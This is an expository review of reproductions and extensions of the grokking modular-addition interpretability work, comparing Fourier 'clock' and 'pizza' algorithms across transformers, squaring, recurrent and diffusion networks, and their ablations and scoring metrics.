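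575-lab convincingly explains the clouds. Its p = 113 network had four frequencies of similar strength, each with its own circle in its own plane. The top two principal components captured only 30% of the variance and mixed several circles. When 575-lab projected the embedding onto each frequency's plane separately, all four circles appeared. Between 97.6% and 99.6% of the variation within each plane was at the intended frequency, against a baseline of about 50%.

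A circle can still appear under PCA if one frequency is much stronger than the others, so feifan's plots may be right too. But feifan also says that consecutive numbers such as 5 and 6 sit next to each other on the circle. At frequency k, consecutive numbers are k steps apart, so they are adjacent only at frequency 1 (or its equivalent, 112). The claim can't be true of the network with key frequencies 12, 14 and 19, where 5 and 6 would be at least 12 steps apart.

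In 575-lab's checkpoints, the circle at frequency 34 was clean by epoch 4,100, less than halfway to the jump in test accuracy, and the other three followed between epochs 8,400 and 10,300. This fits the claim that part of the mechanism exists before test performance improves. It is weak evidence for the rest of the account because 575-lab examined only the embedding and does not report testing whether the network was using the early circle.

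Only feifan reports a new ablation with numbers. Removing frequencies 12, 14 and 19 cut accuracy from 99% to about 1%, the level expected from guessing among 113 answers. Removing three random frequencies lowered it by one or two percentage points. feifan wanted a fairer comparison, removing random frequencies with the same total strength, but this was impossible because the key frequencies held around 80% of the total.

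### Shared code and shared mistakes

These reruns are not fully independent. Balcells borrowed heavily from the ARENA exercise and believes that Nanda wrote most of the code for the part on training. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* uses TransformerLens, a library that Nanda created, and stores its network in a file called grokking_demo, much like the grokking notebook that comes with the library. 575-lab is probably the exception. Its checkpoints are in a format made for JAX, Google's machine-learning framework, whereas Nanda and colleagues used PyTorch.

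According to *Capstone*, an anonymous study guide from arena-in-12-weeks, the ARENA course supplies a trained checkpoint so that students can skip the long training run, and its notebook reproduces the plots from Nanda's write-up. This is sensible for teaching, but it means that students who complete the exercise all analyse the same network.

Balcells's published notebook contains an error that could spread this way. The function that assigns each neuron to a frequency loops over frequencies 1 to 55, although p = 113 has 56. The error is harmless here because no key frequency named so far is 56, but the function would misclassify neurons in a network that used that frequency.

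The same function has a second problem, which may matter more. It calculates the share of a neuron's variation that one frequency explains by dividing by a total that leaves out products of waves at two different frequencies, so the share can come out too high. A later function in the notebook divides by the full total. Yet the first function yields exactly 433 well-explained neurons, the number in the 2023 paper. The paper's count may well come from the same formula, in which case the match does not independently confirm that count.

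This is hard to settle from the original code, because the code for that figure seems to be missing. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of unsigned notes apparently by Sheridan Feucht (the site's user name is sfeucht), points out the gap. It also notes that the paper describes a two-dimensional Fourier transform over a and b, while the code builds the waves by hand from products such as cos(wa) cos(wb) instead of calling PyTorch's ready-made function.

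The two methods produce the same information but arrange it differently. The library function puts waves in a + b and waves in a − b in separate entries. The handmade version uses the same products for both, so cos(w(a + b)) appears as two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. A reader who followed the text but used the library function would get a correct table that looks quite unlike the published one, which is also correct.

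Some of the explanations also contain errors. Balcells first gives the identity for the cosine of a sum correctly but later gets the sign wrong, and the error carries through to the formula for the logits. The study guide describes the two progress measures, restricted and excluded loss, as amounts of weight in the network, but both are losses measured after an ablation. These errors don't affect the experiments, but someone learning the method from these pages could easily implement the wrong measurement.

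In March 2023, Nanda also replicated the work with Jess Smith, another author of the paper, in a three-part video coding session, *A Walkthrough of Reverse-Engineering Modular Addition* (Nanda, 2023). They trained a network, reverse-engineered it and tracked its progress measures. The session makes the method easier to follow, but it is not an outside check, since both already knew what they were looking for.

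A formal reproducibility report on Nanda and colleagues' paper would carry more weight, but a web search turns up none. The ML Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to re-test published machine-learning papers, did produce a report on grokking. Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023), in *[Re] “Towards Understanding Grokking”*, tried to reproduce a different paper, about the conditions under which networks memorise, grok or fail to learn.

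The informal reruns show that the effect is easy to obtain with little compute. Training took about 2 minutes on a graphics processor for *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, while 575-lab needed 21 minutes with one or roughly three hours without. The periodic embeddings appeared each time someone looked for them. But nearly all of these networks have the original architecture and prime, so they provide little evidence about how general the mechanism is. They also provide little evidence that the trigonometric interpretation is correct, because a network that combined the same waves in some other way could pass most of the tests that these readers repeated.

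## Reproductions in other architectures and on other operations

A transformer can multiply two waves in its attention heads or in its ReLU layer, and Nanda and colleagues left much of the multiplication in the ReLU layer unexplained. Replacing these parts shows whether the Fourier solution depends on them. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023), which appeared in the same month as Nanda and colleagues' 2023 paper, uses a network with no attention and no ReLU. Gromov, then at Meta AI and the University of Maryland, cites the 2022 write-up by Nanda and Lieberum, so he already knew of a trigonometric solution in transformers, but the network and the derivation are his own.

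### Squaring a sum of two waves

Gromov's network has a single hidden layer and takes a and b as one-hot vectors. Each hidden neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the total. The score for each candidate c is a weighted sum of these squares.

Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task. With w = 2πk/p, a neuron of frequency k has

- the input weight cos(wa + φ₁) for the number a,
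- the input weight cos(wb + φ₂) for the number b,
- the output weight cos(wc + φ₃) for the candidate c.

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and φ₃ has to equal φ₁ + φ₂. If x stands for wa + φ₁ and y for wb + φ₂, the neuron computes

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½cos 2x + ½cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

The last two terms come from the cross term 2 cos x cos y, which is the product of waves that the addition identities call for. The output weight then multiplies cos(x + y) by cos(wc + φ₃), which gives

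½cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃).

Because φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases drop out of the cosine in a + b − c, leaving the term used in the clock formula. Every other term keeps a random phase, so when the network sums many neurons, the useful terms reinforce each other and the rest mostly cancel. The ReLU neurons of the original transformer also produced large unwanted terms, and the 2023 explanation was missing an account of how those terms cancel. The phase rule explains the cancellation for squaring neurons.

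Networks that Gromov trained with p = 97 learned nearly the same solution. Their weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around 0, more so with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. They reached perfect test accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, probably because training can tune the phases, which are random in the formula. The learned waves were a little noisier than the formula's. The same weights also solve the task with ReLU in place of squaring if the layer is wide enough, although Gromov supports this only by experiment.

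Gromov's formula is stronger evidence than a good fit to a trained network, since anyone can use it to build a network and check that the network adds. His networks also grokked without the weight decay or other regularization that the original transformer needed. Gromov and three co-authors later found similar periodic weights in networks that add four numbers (Doshi et al., 2024, *Grokking Modular Polynomials*).

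### A small ReLU network

Pearce and colleagues returned to ReLU but kept the single hidden layer. They first gave a network the numbers 0 to 66 already placed on a circle, and training found a perfect solution with five neurons and 20 parameters. The neurons' input weights pointed in evenly spaced directions around the circle, and their output weights were spaced at twice the angle. This matches Gromov's phase rule, under which φ₃ is double φ₁ when φ₁ and φ₂ are equal.

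With squaring in place of ReLU, Pearce and colleagues prove that this construction is exact. Five evenly spaced phases cancel the unwanted terms completely, so the network doesn't need a crowd of random ones. The score of candidate c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor picks out the right answer. The first factor is not in the clock formula. It appears because a and b share the same input weights, which leaves some terms that cancel in Gromov's network. It can be very small: at frequency 1 with p = 67, it is 1 when a = b but only about 0.0005 when a and b are 33 apart. With only this frequency, the network would then score the right answer barely higher than the others. A second frequency helps because its first factor is small at other differences. Transformers with uniform attention show a similar dependence on a − b.

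Pearce and colleagues then trained a network with 24 ReLU neurons and no built-in circle. It learned frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. When they grouped its neurons by frequency and plotted the phases, they found the same star-shaped pattern as in the five-neuron network. Each group's output was close to a wave in a + b. The neurons of frequency 7 suddenly formed this pattern just as the test loss improved after a plateau at 45,000 steps. The match looks convincing, but the evidence for it is only visual, so it is hard to say how much of the network's behaviour the construction accounts for.

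### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on the original task with p = 113, using 30% of the pairs. Its state was a vector of 256 numbers, and its nonlinearity was tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The test loss reached zero after about 4,000 epochs.

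The embedding, the internal states and the output weights all concentrated on the same six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Rangamani also found that the embedding and the output weights each needed only 12 independent directions for perfect accuracy, one cosine and one sine per frequency. When he removed the important directions from all the weight matrices, accuracy fell to 0.885%, or one in 113.

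Removing any single frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing several was another matter.

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.885% |

The clock formula predicts this, since removing each frequency reduces the correct answer's margin over the others. Balcells found that the original transformer also tolerates the loss of one frequency.

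Rangamani's last test fitted waves in a + b to the final state, along the directions that the output weights read. The relative errors were between 0.3% and 1.7%. He concludes that this is a complete description of how the network adds, but the fits only show what the final state contains, not how two passes through tanh turned separate waves into waves of the sum. Outside readers found the same gap in the 2023 paper. The study is still a thorough check of the features and the output formula by someone outside the original team. Further runs with 30 to 70% of the data gave six to eight frequencies each.

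### An image generator that adds letters

The reproduction that differs most from the original experiment so far is by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Kim and colleagues used the handwritten letters A to W for the numbers 0 to 22. Their model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for the sum modulo 23.

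They trained on 90% of the pairs and always kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split. This keeps the mirror images of test pairs out of the training set, a leak that affects many grokking experiments. The test set has only about 53 ordered pairs.

In the simplest version, each number always had the same picture. The model memorised its training pairs, and much later its accuracy on the others jumped to nearly perfect. Four of the 11 possible frequencies dominated its attention layer: 1, 3, 7 and 9. To look for the addition identities, Kim and colleagues estimated the directions in the network's activations that go with each answer and fitted the activations along them. For the cosine at frequency 1 they found

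138,910 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 139,849 sin(wa) sin(wb),

where the identity requires equal and opposite coefficients. At the four frequencies, the identities explained 87 to 96% of the variance, compared with 1% or less at the other seven.

These measurements come from just before the nonlinear step of the feedforward layer (the counterpart of the ReLU layer), so attention must already have computed the products. In the original transformer, attention could have supplied products at only two of the five key frequencies. The diffusion model therefore computes the same waves in a + b in a partly different way.

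The embedding also differed in that it was not concentrated on the four frequencies, which became visible only in the attention layer. Someone who ran only the usual first test, a Fourier transform of the embedding, might have concluded that this model does not use the mechanism.

In a harder version with 256 pictures per letter, the network needed an extra layer before attention to sort the pictures by letter. It then reached about 94% accuracy and used five frequencies. Kim and colleagues also interrupted the drawing process and inserted a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model could correct the letter when they did this early, but never from step 20 of 50 onward. The concentration on a few frequencies faded over the same period, so the model apparently computes the sum early and uses the later steps to draw the picture. The same pattern appeared at six other moduli, including 27, 35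 and 39, so the modulus does not have to be prime.

The waves and the dependence on a + b appear in all four networks, but the multiplication can take place in squaring neurons, ReLU neurons, a recurrent tanh layer or attention. The 2023 description is therefore more accurate about what the networks compute than about how each part contributes.

### Why some networks use every frequency

Gromov's networks used all the available frequencies, while the transformers used a handful. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, give a mathematical reason for using all the frequencies. They define a network's margin as the smallest lead, across all input pairs, of the correct answer's score over the highest wrong answer's score. Larger weights produce a larger lead in any network of this type, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose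 weights have the same total size.

Their theorem concerns networks like Gromov's, with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. If such a network has the largest possible margin, each of its active neurons has a single frequency and phases that satisfy φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, and each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

Dividing the same total strength among all the frequencies, instead of the five in the earlier example, about doubles the correct answer's lead. With p = 113 and all 56 frequencies at strength 1, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −½, so the lead is 56.5, slightly more than the total strength. With five frequencies, the total strength was 5 but the lead was only 2.41, because some wrong answers lined up with several waves.

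The theorem says something about training only under several assumptions:

- The neurons square their input.
- The penalty on the weights is tiny, and training finds the best possible solution under it.
- The penalty adds up the cubed length of each neuron's weight vector, where ordinary weight decay uses the square.
- The training data contain all p² pairs.

The last assumption leaves no pairs for a test, so the theorem cannot explain grokking. It does explain why training would favour waves over other solutions that fit the same table. Morwani and colleagues construct one such alternative, a network with 2p² neurons that stores each pair. It gets every answer right and has a flat Fourier spectrum, but its margin is lower than the wave solution's.

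They tested the prediction on networks with 500 neurons and p = 71. With squaring neurons and the cubic penalty, almost all the strength in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty, which the theorem does not cover, the typical share was still around 90%. In both cases, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

A shortage of neurons may explain why the network of Pearce and colleagues is sparse. If a clean wave takes about five neurons, as in their construction, the network's 24 neurons have room for four frequencies, which is how many it used. But the original transformer used only five frequencies even though it had 512 neurons, more than the 448 that the theorem requires for p = 113.

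| Network | Frequencies used | How the numbers reach the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring, p = 97 | All 48, if wide enough | Directly |
| Squaring or ReLU, p = 71 | All 35 | Directly |
| ReLU, p = 67 | 4 of 33 | Through an embedding |
| Recurrent, p = 113 | 6 of 56 | Through an embedding |
| Diffusion model, p = 23 | 4 of 11 | Through an embedding and attention |
| Original transformer, p = 113 | 5 of 56 | Through an embedding and attention |

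The right-hand column suggests that a shared embedding explains why some networks use only a few frequencies better than depth does. In the networks that use every frequency, each neuron has its own weight for each number, whereas in the others all the neurons draw on a shared embedding. When weight decay acts on two matrices that a network multiplies together, it tends to favour a product with few independent directions, and each frequency needs two of them. In Rangamani's results, the number of directions was always twice the number of frequencies, which fits this explanation. The explanation is a conjecture, though, and Rangamani leaves the cause of the sparsity open. The networks also differ in width, data and penalty, any of which may matter.

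### Frequencies as group representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each combination. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, called the cyclic group of order 113. Another group is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. In S5, unlike in addition, the result can depend on which comes first.

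Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether networks learn all such groups in the same way. Their answer relies on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. They propose that a network

1. looks up the matrices for a and b,
2. multiplies them,
3. multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c and takes the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries.

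The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct answer. For the cyclic group, the matrices are rotations of the plane. The matrix for a rotates by the angle wa, the product for a and b rotates by w(a + b), and the final trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the clock formula up to a factor of 2. The frequencies k correspond to the group's different irreducible representations, which are the ones that do not split into smaller representations.

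In the study's main network, trained on S5, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only those two lowered the loss by 70%. The study uses the same kinds of evidence as the 2023 paper, and two of its three authors are from the original team, so it extends the theory but is not an independent check of it.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which all networks use mechanisms from the same family, from strong universality, in which they all learn the same features and circuits. They found evidence only for weak universality, because the choice of representations and the order of learning varied from run to run, much as key frequencies do in modular addition.

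Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) challenged their account of permutation groups. They also studied S5, along with the larger group S6, and found circuits based on cosets, as Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Discrete-Log Clock*. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the even rearrangements of five objects form a subgroup, and the odd ones are its coset. Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried to unify the two accounts. They tested explanations by using them to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy, a stricter standard than a good fit.

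The dispute has little direct bearing on addition modulo a prime. The size of a subgroup divides the size of the group, so a cyclic group of prime order, such as 113, has no subgroups except the single element 0 and the whole group. Exact cosets are therefore not useful there. But the dispute shows that two teams can analyse networks trained on the same group, find good evidence and reach different conclusions about the algorithm, which is a reason for caution about the clock too.

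### Multiplication in the wrong order

Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to be an exception to the sparse Fourier mechanism. Gromov's networks could learn it, but he had no formula for their weights. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that a transformer trained on multiplication used all frequencies equally, with a bias towards cosines.

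There was good reason to doubt this conclusion, because multiplication, like division, reduces to arithmetic on exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵. Powers of 2 repeat every four steps modulo 5, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, and 3 × 4 is 2. The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm. If a network learns addition modulo 112 with a few waves, it should learn multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 113 the same way. The waves will then run through the numbers in the order of their logarithms.

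Nguyen tested this with the settings of Nanda and colleagues, changing only the operation and leaving out zero. The network grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then analysed the trained weights twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once with them ordered by their logarithms to base 3.

| Measure | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
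| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. The two columns describe the same network and differ only in the Fourier transform used to analyze it, so a researcher who looked only at the middle column would have wrongly reported that the mechanism fails to reproduce on multiplication.

Number theory explains why the usual order produces such an even spectrum. A cosine and sine of one frequency in the logarithms, taken together, have exactly the same strength at every ordinary frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2, so a solution that is sparse in the logarithms looks dense in the usual order. With p = 5, for instance, a pair at frequency 1 in the logarithms splits equally between ordinary frequencies 1 and 2. Even frequencies in the logarithms become pure cosines in the usual order and odd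 ones become pure sines, so the cosine bias that Furuta and colleagues saw may just mean that their network relied mostly on even frequencies.

It matters that the logarithmic order comes from the structure of the task, because reordering data until a pattern appears would generally be a dubious method. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports that, for p = 97, switching to logarithms raised the Fourier concentration for multiplication by up to 5.9 times. The same switch cut the concentration for addition, which serves as a control, to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its previous value, so logarithms evidently do not make every network look sparse.

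The idea also predates these two papers. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (July 2024), a study mainly of kernel machines, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues used the discrete logarithm to reorder the features learned for multiplication. Nguyen writes that Doshi and colleagues had already derived weights for multiplication that contain the logarithm, which fills the gap that Gromov left in 2023.

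Nguyen gives strong evidence for the features but weaker evidence for the algorithm. The paper, a short single-author workshop contribution, derives the clock formula for logarithms but does not report how well the formula fits the logits, and it contains no ablations. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal but finds it in about 80% of seeds and does not describe the others.

Removing frequency 47 would be an especially informative ablation, because it is the only odd one among the four key frequencies. A wave of even frequency has the same value at a number and at its negative (5 and 108, for example), because their logarithms are 56 apart. If the network works as Nguyen describes, it should be unable to distinguish the right answer from its negative without frequency 47, and its accuracy should be near 50%.

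## The clock and the pizza: a second algorithm in similar networks

Finding the expected waves in a network does not show how the network combines them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks whose embeddings form the circles the clock algorithm needs, and found that some of them add numbers using a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm. All four authors were at MIT, and none was on the original team. They gave an oral presentation of the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

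### Two networks that differ in their attention

The main experiments use p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs. Model A and Model B are both one-layer ReLU transformers with 128 values per embedding, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They receive a and b without an equals sign and give their answer at the position of b.

Model B has ordinary attention. In Model A, attention is constant: every position gets a weight of 1 whatever the input, so the layer just adds up what it carries over from a and b. That makes Model A nearly the same as a network without attention that receives the sum of the two embeddings. Model A turned out to use the pizza algorithm and Model B the clock. (The opening of the paper's fourth section swaps the two labels by mistake.)

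Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs for 20,000 epochs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2. They chose a small prime and a large training set to speed up the experiments, and discarded the minority of runs that did not reach 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs. They used a different prime, a larger share of training data and stronger weight decay than the original experiment, so this was not a rerun of it. With this much data there is usually little delay before generalisation, so the results have little bearing on grokking.

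### From the midpoint to the answer

Both algorithms start by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/59 for some frequency k. The clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b, which requires products of waves. The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which requires only addition. By the identities for sums of cosines and sines, the midpoint is

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

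The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle the network needs. The size of the factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts it on the opposite side.

With p = 5 and k = 1, the numbers 3 and 4 are at 216° and 288°. Their midpoint is in the direction 252°, and doubling this gives 504°, or 144°, which is the angle for 2. The numbers 0 and 4 are at 0° and 288°. Half the sum of their angles is 144°, but their midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 324°. Doubling either angle gives 288°, the angle for 4, so the answer is the same. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line, and the region close to each line forms a pair of opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called the pizza.

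The remaining step is to double an angle, for which absolute values are good enough:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. A ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues give the following example of a complete pizza algorithm.

1. Compute α = ½|cos wa + cos wb| − ½|sin wa + sin wb|. This is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)).
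2. Compute β in the same way, but with wa and wb each reduced by 45°. This is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin(w(a + b)).
3. Give each candidate c the logit α cos(wc) + β sin(wc).

The result is

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock formula. The first is new and makes the network's confidence depend on how far apart a and b are on the circle.

This example needs only eight ReLU neurons per frequency, but trained networks use a messier combination. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one network with two hidden layers and no attention, and found 44 neurons acting on its main circle. For a point at angle t (in radians), the neurons' combined output along one output direction was close to 8 cos(2t + 2). The angle is doubled and shifted, so the network does perform the key step. Working out exactly what the ReLU layer does in one-layer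 transformers required a separate study.

Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the waves of a and b at one frequency has cos(w(a − b)/2) as a factor if it treats a and b alike. A squaring layer squares this factor, as Pearce and colleagues found in their five-neuron construction. Because the extra factor does not depend on the details of the construction, Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its logits rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

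### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

The pizza algorithm works poorly when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then at the centre and has no direction. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite.

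Model A used three main circles, at frequencies 17, 3 and 44 (equivalent to 15). Suppose a = 30 and b = 4, so the difference is 26 and the right answer is 34. The table gives the positions of the two numbers on each circle, in steps of 1/59 of a full turn.

| Frequency | Position of 30 | Position of 4 | Steps apart | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 38 | 9 | 29 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 31 | 12 | 19 | 0.53 |
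| 44 | 22 | 58 | 23 | 0.34 |

On the circle at frequency 17, the two numbers are as close to opposite as possible. A network that computed the formula perfectly would still rank 34 first with this circle alone, but its lead over the next answer would be only about 0.00015, so a tiny approximation error could change the answer.

The other two circles put the correct answer, 34, ahead. If all three circles have the same strength, 34 scores 0.90 and the strongest wrong answers, 14 and 54, score 0.82. The lead is only 0.07, compared with 1.06 when a = b and all three factors are 1. A clock with the same frequencies would have a lead of 1.06 for every pair.

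Zhong and colleagues tested how much Model A depends on several circles by keeping only some of the principal components of its embedding, a procedure they call circle isolation. With one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula suggests. With three circles, they report an accuracy of 91.4% in the main text and 99.7% in a footnote, and don't explain the difference. Model B answered every pair correctly with three circles. With one circle, Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

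Model A also had a second remedy. For each main circle of frequency k, its embedding contained a weaker one at frequency 2k, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. Numbers that are nearly opposite at frequency k are close together at 2k, because doubling turns half a circle into a whole one. The midpoint on the new circle already points in the direction w(a + b), so the network does not have to double the angle again. The contribution to the logit is

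−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 30 and 4 at frequency 17, the first factor is 0.999, almost the maximum, where the main circle is weakest. But the factor is −1 when a = b, so the accompanying circle then counts against the right answer. It can help a main circle but could not solve the task alone. The three accompanying circles by themselves reached only 16.7% accuracy.

This formula explained more than 97% of the variance in the logits for each accompanying circle in isolation. This is strong evidence for the pizza interpretation, because these extra circles would be hard to explain if the network added angles as a clock does. But the trained network barely used them. It answered every pair correctly with all six circles, and 99.7% of pairs without the accompanying ones.

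Accompanying circles may matter more early in training. In another constant-attention network, removing one after 600 epochs lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses and later shrink under weight decay.

### Two scores for classifying networks

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two scores. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of b. Let Q(a, b, c) be the logit of candidate c, and let E_a and E_b be the two embeddings. For a set S of triples (a, b, c), the score is

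s = (1/|S|) Σ sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b),

where the sum runs over S and sim(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|) is the cosine similarity. The score can range from −1 to 1. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples per network.

Distance irrelevance concerns only the logits of correct answers. Let L(i, j) be the logit that the network gives to i + j for the input (i, j). The score is

q = [(1/p) Σ_d std_i L(i, i + d)] / std L,

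where d runs over all p differences, std_i is the standard deviation over all pairs with the difference d, and std L is the standard deviation over all pairs. If the logit depends only on the difference between the inputs, then it does not vary among pairs with the same difference, and q is 0. If the difference makes no contribution to the variation, q is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

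| Score | Model A | Model B | Exact pizza formula | Exact clock formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% | 100% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 | Undefined |

The last two columns follow from the formulas. In the clock formula, the gradient with respect to E_a is the circle point for c − b, and the gradient with respect to E_b is the circle point for c − a. Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs. Model B's score of 33.36% is well below Model A's but also well above the 0 expected of a perfect clock. The gap from 0 is too large to be explained by sampling only 100 triples, so something in Model B treats a and b more alike than the formula does.

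Model A's score of 99.37% rules out the clock formula, but any algorithm that works from the sum of the two embeddings would pass this test just as well. A network that receives only that sum must respond in the same way to a change in either embedding. Model A could deviate from this only because a shortcut carries b past the attention layer.

Distance irrelevance has a different weakness. It is undefined for a perfect clock, which would give every correct answer the same logit and make both standard deviations in the ratio 0. In a real clock, it measures the remaining irregularities. When Zhong and colleagues isolated Model B's circles, they found that these irregularities depended on a + b. They had not expected this, and conjecture that the network adds the angles almost without error but reads off the answer imperfectly.

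The most direct evidence comes from fitting the two formulas to all 205,379 logits of Model A after circle isolation.

| Isolated circle | FVE of the clock formula | FVE of the pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The clock and pizza formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance in the logits even if they followed the pizza formula exactly. Its 75% on Model A therefore need not mean that the model is partly a clock, and the result clearly favours the pizza formula. A researcher who tried only the clock formula could easily mistake a pizza for a clock with some noise.

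*Clustering and Alignment*, a 2024 study of training dynamics by other researchers, also reports finding the pizza algorithm in its networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recomputed both scores using every possible triple instead of 100. Distance irrelevance scores for networks with constant attention overlapped substantially with those for networks with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity separated the two groups better, but not in every case.

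Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network are very close on these scores. Their own statistical comparison does not quite support this, since the difference in gradient symmetricity comes out as very strong. They also trained with much less weight decay than Model A and Model B, twice as many neurons, and 90% of the pairs, and they used different settings for the two kinds of attention. So the overlap is a good reason not to classify a single network by either score alone, but it does not show that the scores of the 2023 networks were wrong.

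### Varying attention and width

Model A and Model B are two ends of a scale. For the networks in between, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate α. If M is the table of attention weights that a head has computed and J is a table of the same size filled with ones, the head uses

αM + (1 − α)J.

Attention is ordinary at α = 1 and constant at α = 0. They trained one-layer transformers of width 128 at random attention rates, then also varied the width between 32 and 512. The width is the number of values in each embedding, and the number of neurons was always four times the width. They also trained transformers with two, three and four layers.

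Low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks. For a given width, the change was fairly sharp, and it came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the linear layers, which become more capable as the network widens, while each attention weight is still a single number. Wider networks therefore rely less on attention.

The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately. Changing the width also changes several parts of the network at once, including the number of neurons and the size of each head. They describe the boundary between pizzas and clocks as almost straight, but they drew the line in their plots with logistic regression, which in its basic form can only produce straight boundaries. Evidence for the shape therefore has to come from the scatter of individual runs. For the regression, they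 counted a distance irrelevance below 0.6 as pizza-like, although elsewhere they give 0.4 as the typical upper limit for pizzas.

If the trend holds, a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues looked for such a network at width 1,024 and found one after several tries. Its distance irrelevance was 0.156 and its gradient symmetricity 0.995, which makes it at least as pizza-like as Model A. This case matters because the network could have used attention for multiplication but did not. Zhong and colleagues do not give the number of tries, so it is unclear how common such networks are.

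Some runs had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks may be hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. A score averaged over the whole network cannot establish this, because it would be much the same if every circle worked in some intermediate way. Telling the two apart would require isolating each circle in these networks and fitting both formulas to it.

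In a network with ordinary attention, the logits depended on a − b early in training, as in the pizza algorithm, but this dependence gradually faded. Analyzing an early checkpoint might therefore lead to a different conclusion about the algorithm than analyzing the finished network.

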